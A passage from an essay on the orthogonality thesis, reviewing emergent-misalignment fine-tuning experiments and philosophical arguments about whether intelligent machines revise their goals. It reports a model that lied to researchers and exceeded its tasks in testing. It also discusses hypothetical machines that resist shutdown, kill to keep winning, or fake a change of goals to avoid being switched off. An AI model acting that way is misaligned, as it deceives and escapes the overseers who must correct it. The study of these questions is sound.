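Several models behaved much worse after training while keeping almost all their ability, as one would expect if ability and behaviour can vary separately. Larger models were not clearly more resistant to this change. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect lost ability, especially since Domingues and colleagues count hallucination, or making things up, as one of the eight behaviours. Most of the models also gave noticeably more confused answers after training. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of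 that model's unusual architecture untouched.

These experiments support the possibility claim only for systems about as capable as today's, and only if the systems' behaviour reflects goals. A model that recommends robbing a bank may be playing a character rather than wanting anyone to rob one. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, which is a reason for caution about inferring goals from behaviour.

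In practice, behaviour does not vary freely, and bad habits tend to come together. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models usually became more broadly misaligned the better they learned the narrow task. They tried several training schedules on one set of risky financial advice, and none did much less damage to the model's other behaviour while teaching the bad advice equally well. They cite earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which a model could become bad in general more easily than in only one field.

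Good behavior also generalizes across domains. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. If a model's goals had nothing to do with the rest of its training, health advice should not have corrected misalignment that came from training on code.

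Most of these researchers used harmful data on purpose, which matters when judging how likely bad goals are. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were bad. A developer would probably notice mistakes on that scale. However, some misalignment has also followed from data that nobody designed to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a website. The answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment, along with some incoherence, after training GPT-4o on harmless text by human writers. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers that a language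 model had written from the same material did. The form of the data may therefore matter as much as its subject.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a case from outside the laboratory experiments. Gangwar (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. Moon (2026), citing the *New York Times* in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, likewise reports that the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

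OpenAI was presumably trying to make this model both more capable and better behaved, so the case is better evidence of how likely a capable model is to behave badly than experiments with deliberately bad data. It shows that more ability does not reliably bring better behaviour, even when a developer wants both. It is weaker evidence of a bad final goal, because a model might lie or exceed its instructions just to finish an assigned task. We also cannot infer from one cancelled release how often this happens, and tests caught the problem before the public could use the model.

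## The objection that intelligent agents revise their goals

Armstrong's ideal agent receives its reward function before it plans anything, and nothing it learns can change that function. Critics of the orthogonality thesis object that intelligent agents revise their goals. People work out what they want as they go along, and a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous might have to do the same. Some of these critics expect such a machine to become moral, while others expect only that it would lose interest in goals as odd as counting grains of sand.

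### Goals too complicated to write down

Steve Petersen argues from Bostrom's own assumptions that a superintelligent machine would probably be ethical. He begins with Bostrom's point that nobody could write out a complicated goal in full before switching a machine on. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if it would snap on first use. It also leaves open whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it together. The last question matters because a machine whose paperclips had to be useful would be much less dangerous.

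The machine would therefore have to learn the details of its goal, which leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. A machine can easily learn a goal that is a means to something else. For example, it can try mining ore and continue if this produces more paperclips. But if it revises its final goal because that goal falls short of some standard, then meeting the standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

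Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. He follows the specificationists, philosophers who think practical reasoning includes making vague aims more definite. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, it is hard to say whether he has a new final goal or a better idea of the happiness he always wanted. A machine could similarly look for the version of its goal that best fits its beliefs and other aims. It would reject a version that both required and prohibited very short clips, or one that required a nonexistent material. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself.

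He does not rely on Korsgaard's claim that coherent agency is enough for morality. He adds some beliefs about itself that a superintelligent machine would have:

1. A coherent agent's goals must fit together over time. Hortense, who plots against her Tuesday self, fails to achieve this.
2. Software can split and copy itself, so a machine can't draw a sharp line between its future self and separate descendants that continue its project. It will want all these successors to share its goal.
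3. (Contested) The machine is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so learning their goals is highly relevant to learning its own, and may be the same thing. They wanted paperclips that hold paper together.
4. (Contested) There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's. Even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an office supply store, the machine would look beyond her to everyone else.
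5. Making everyone's goals cohere in order to decide what to do is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

### From evidence about a goal to the goal itself

The claim that machines must learn complicated goals is plausible, but a machine can acquire a goal without reasoning about it. For example, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on bad car advice, the training also gave it other bad habits. The model didn't develop them by looking for the most coherent version of a vague aim.

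If a machine does reason about its goal, it can coherently interpret that goal in many ways. It could count staples as paperclips or exclude them, and it could want clips that nobody will ever use. Petersen therefore needs to appeal to the designers' intentions to choose among these interpretations.

A paperclip-making machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will make more paperclips if they share its goal. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Petersen acknowledges that extending coherence back to predecessors is his own addition to the premises he takes from Bostrom. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family shop can understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a dentist, and nobody would call her incoherent.

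Petersen could reply that the poisoner already knows what she wants, while the machine is still finding out. This is a better argument, but it does not show that the machine must adopt its designers' goals. Suppose the poisoner asks an accomplice to "take care of" her uncle. He isn't sure what she means, so he works out what she wants. This tells him what to do only because he already wants to do as she asks. He also learns what the uncle wants, such as two sugars in his tea, but uses this only to poison him.

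A designer could give a machine a goal like the accomplice's. In a later essay, Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine considers many utility functions U, estimates the probability that each is the one in the envelope, and averages them to value a possible world w:

value of w = Σ P(U is the right function, given w) × U(w)

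Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.9 to a function that values only useful paperclips and 0.1 to one that values any paperclips. Turning a town into paperclips scores −100 on the first and +100 on the second. The weighted average is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = −80, so the machine leaves the town alone. What it learns about the author of the envelope affects everything it does, but its goal was always to do what the envelope says, and Bostrom points out that this learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

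If the machine's goal were instead to increase the number on a counter, it would also study its designers, but only to find out how they had wired the counter. Evidence about what people want therefore guides a machine in the right way if someone has given it a goal that refers to what people want, but Petersen needs this to happen automatically.

The step from the designers' goals to everyone's is also doubtful. Even if there is no sharp line between the designers and other people, it doesn't follow that the machine would give everyone's goals equal weight. If it did consider everyone's goals, they would include Caligula's, and coherence does not determine how much his wishes should count against his victims'. Petersen says the machine would treat these conflicts like conflicts among its own aims. But an agent can resolve a conflict among its own aims by dropping the one that causes the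 most trouble, and it could likewise make humanity's goals coherent by ignoring a minority.

Petersen gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He points out that his premises are much less likely to be true together than separately. For example, six independent premises that are each 82 percent likely have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough not to need learning. He thinks we would still be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and a machine could become superintelligent while pursuing that goal. In his later essay he called the comfort his argument offers "pretty cold".

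### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the orthogonality thesis is used in arguments about AI risk. The argument they address combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its conclusion is that such machines could wipe out humanity.

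Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They take the first to be about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second to be about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the argument can be repaired by using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. They would expect a machine with much greater general intelligence than ours to be able to reflect on its goals and change them, since people can already do this, sometimes for moral reasons. They also doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would threaten anyone's existence. A chess program can beat every human player while knowing nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could play better if it controlled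 the electricity supply.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out which battles matter. A machine that took over the world would have to think like the general, and they ask why it wouldn't also question its own goal. They imagine an improved Go program that realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that this program could never realise that some things are more important than Go.

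But when the general gives up a battle to win the war, she is choosing a means to an aim she already had. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. He sets aside the goal of winning, but he presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before they started playing. In both cases, the person thinks more broadly by considering something else they want. A machine whose only goal was to win at Go would have no other aim to consider.

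### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström replies that a superintelligent machine must be able to reflect on its goals, since people can, but would rarely change its final goal as a result. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal when it compares the two, so it judges them by which one would lead to more paperclips. It will therefore usually keep the goal it has.

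He gives a similar answer about the Go program. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad if doing so made no difference to its chances of winning. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone would not be bad, and greater intelligence should make the program less likely to believe that it would be, just as intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone would be bad without caring, just as it could about the Ten Commandments.

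This seems to answer the charge of ambiguity. The orthogonality thesis allows intelligent agents to reflect on their goals, as long as they could still keep those goals afterwards. To refute it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection tends to move goals towards morality. People do revise their goals, but this is weak evidence of such a tendency, because people have reasoned their way into cruel causes as well as out of them.

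Häggström partly admits a weakness in his account of reflection. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do, not simply to make paperclips. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals. One could explain away any change of goal in this way, much as Shah's utility function can explain any behaviour.

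His account works best for a machine that has one clear goal and decides for itself whether to change it. People don't seem to be like this. Häggström suggests that we try out different aims because we don't know what we want, not because we are more intelligent than the paperclip maximiser. He may be right, but training might give a machine goals as unclear as ours.

### Changing a goal in order to be trusted

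Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal sometimes has a reason to change that goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its paperclip goal.

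Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss many cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In one, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it, but Alice knows in advance that once she has been nice, the machine will have no reason to keep its promise. Suppose the machine can make ten paperclips if she is nice and two if she is mean, and giving the reward would leave it with three fewer. It could alter its utility function so that breaking a promise lowered its utility as much as losing five paperclips.

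| Machine | Utility of paying Alice | Utility of not paying | What Alice does | Paperclips left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 10 | Is mean | 2 |
| Altered | 7 | 5 | Is nice | 7 |

The machine ends up with five more paperclips because it now cares about something besides paperclips. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants.

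The reasoning that leads an agent to make itself trustworthy can also favour changes that look less like moral progress. If two agents have to agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one could gain by making itself unable to bear getting less than $80. An agent could also make itself a better blackmailer. It could even make itself hate green paperclips, so that future enemies would try to hurt it by making them. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by each agreeing to value both things equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change to its goals seemed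 worthwhile at the time.

A machine that really had changed its goals might remain safe for people after it no longer needed them. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that comes to give weight to human flourishing because its programmers might otherwise switch it off. When it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it doesn't want to. But a machine in this position would prefer to fake the change if it could, or to arrange for its old goal to return later.

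The argument also gives people the least protection from a machine far more powerful than everyone around it, which is when they would need protection most. Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis fully applies to such a machine, because it doesn't need others to trust it. They claim only that the thesis fails in some environments. If many equally advanced machines had to compete fiercely to survive, they might all converge on nearly the same goals, but these would be whatever goals were best for survival.

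A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggests that cooperation would be a moral truth in a world that consisted only of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who betrays may suffer for it in later rounds. But a player gains nothing by cooperating if everyone else always betrays. Agents can also cooperate well with one another while robbing everyone else, as Plato's gang of thieves illustrates.

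### Whether values and intelligence develop together

Bostrom describes intelligence and goals as two separate axes. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things did not develop them separately. Animals evolved to notice what mattered to their survival, so their values determined what they learned. Heylighen thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values to filter out what is irrelevant. The difficulty of knowing what to ignore is called the frame problem. For example, a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) sequences, too many for any computer to examine.

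According to Heylighen, language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. They also learn human values, because most writers express views that their readers find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not add that it is a kind of motor sport. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

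The argument about relevance shows that an intelligent agent needs some values, but they don't have to be moral. The poisoner notices who is in the kitchen and ignores the wallpaper, which suits her purpose. She also has to rank some steps above others, but she ranks arsenic above sugar. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, so the fact that values and intelligence evolved together is no reason to expect kindness from them.

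Language models are trained on human writing, which is a better reason to expect them to have something like human morality. But people also write about villains, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that further training can bring out villainous behavior in a model while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, takes a position between Bostrom's view that intelligence and goals vary independently and the view that all intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Taylor thinks that agents' values change as they become more intelligent, but do not fully converge. One reason values change is that an agent's goals depend on the categories it uses to understand the world, and learning changes those categories. Someone who wants to save souls will have to rethink this aim if he comes to doubt that souls exist. A machine that understood the world through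 advanced physics might likewise find "paperclip" an awkward category.

Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice more symmetries. A person may think she would stop being herself if someone replaced her atoms, then change her mind when she learns that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable.

Defenders of orthogonality can answer that goals differ from facts. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* points out that good predictors tend to make similar predictions, because they are all predicting the same world, but agents that are good at steering need not steer towards the same place. Taylor doubts that agents divide neatly into a part that predicts and a part that steers. That doubt seems fair in the case of people, whose ideas about what exists and what matters are often hard to separate.

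Even if Taylor is right, noticing symmetries can make a goal less arbitrary without making it better. Parfit's man might start to care about future Tuesdays once he noticed that pain is the same on every day of the week. But a Caligula who tortured only Romans might notice that foreigners feel pain in the same way and start torturing them too. Taylor denies that superintelligent machines would have to be good. The researcher Wei Dai commented that making machines share our values seems as important as ever, as long as superintelligent machines could end up with values different from ours.

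*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor by predicting which goals would win out under competition. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that it would be at a disadvantage. The machine would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of the world changed, while its rivals could pursue intelligence and power directly. The post therefore predicts that the winning goals would be "neither human morality nor paperclips", but the growth of intelligence itself.

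A paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence as a means to making paperclips, so its disadvantage might be small. The post gives more weight to the possibility that one machine gains control early and prevents others from competing. It argues that the machine would still have to think hard to keep its power, since it would need to watch for new threats and control its own descendants. But a machine could do all of this in order to make paperclips.
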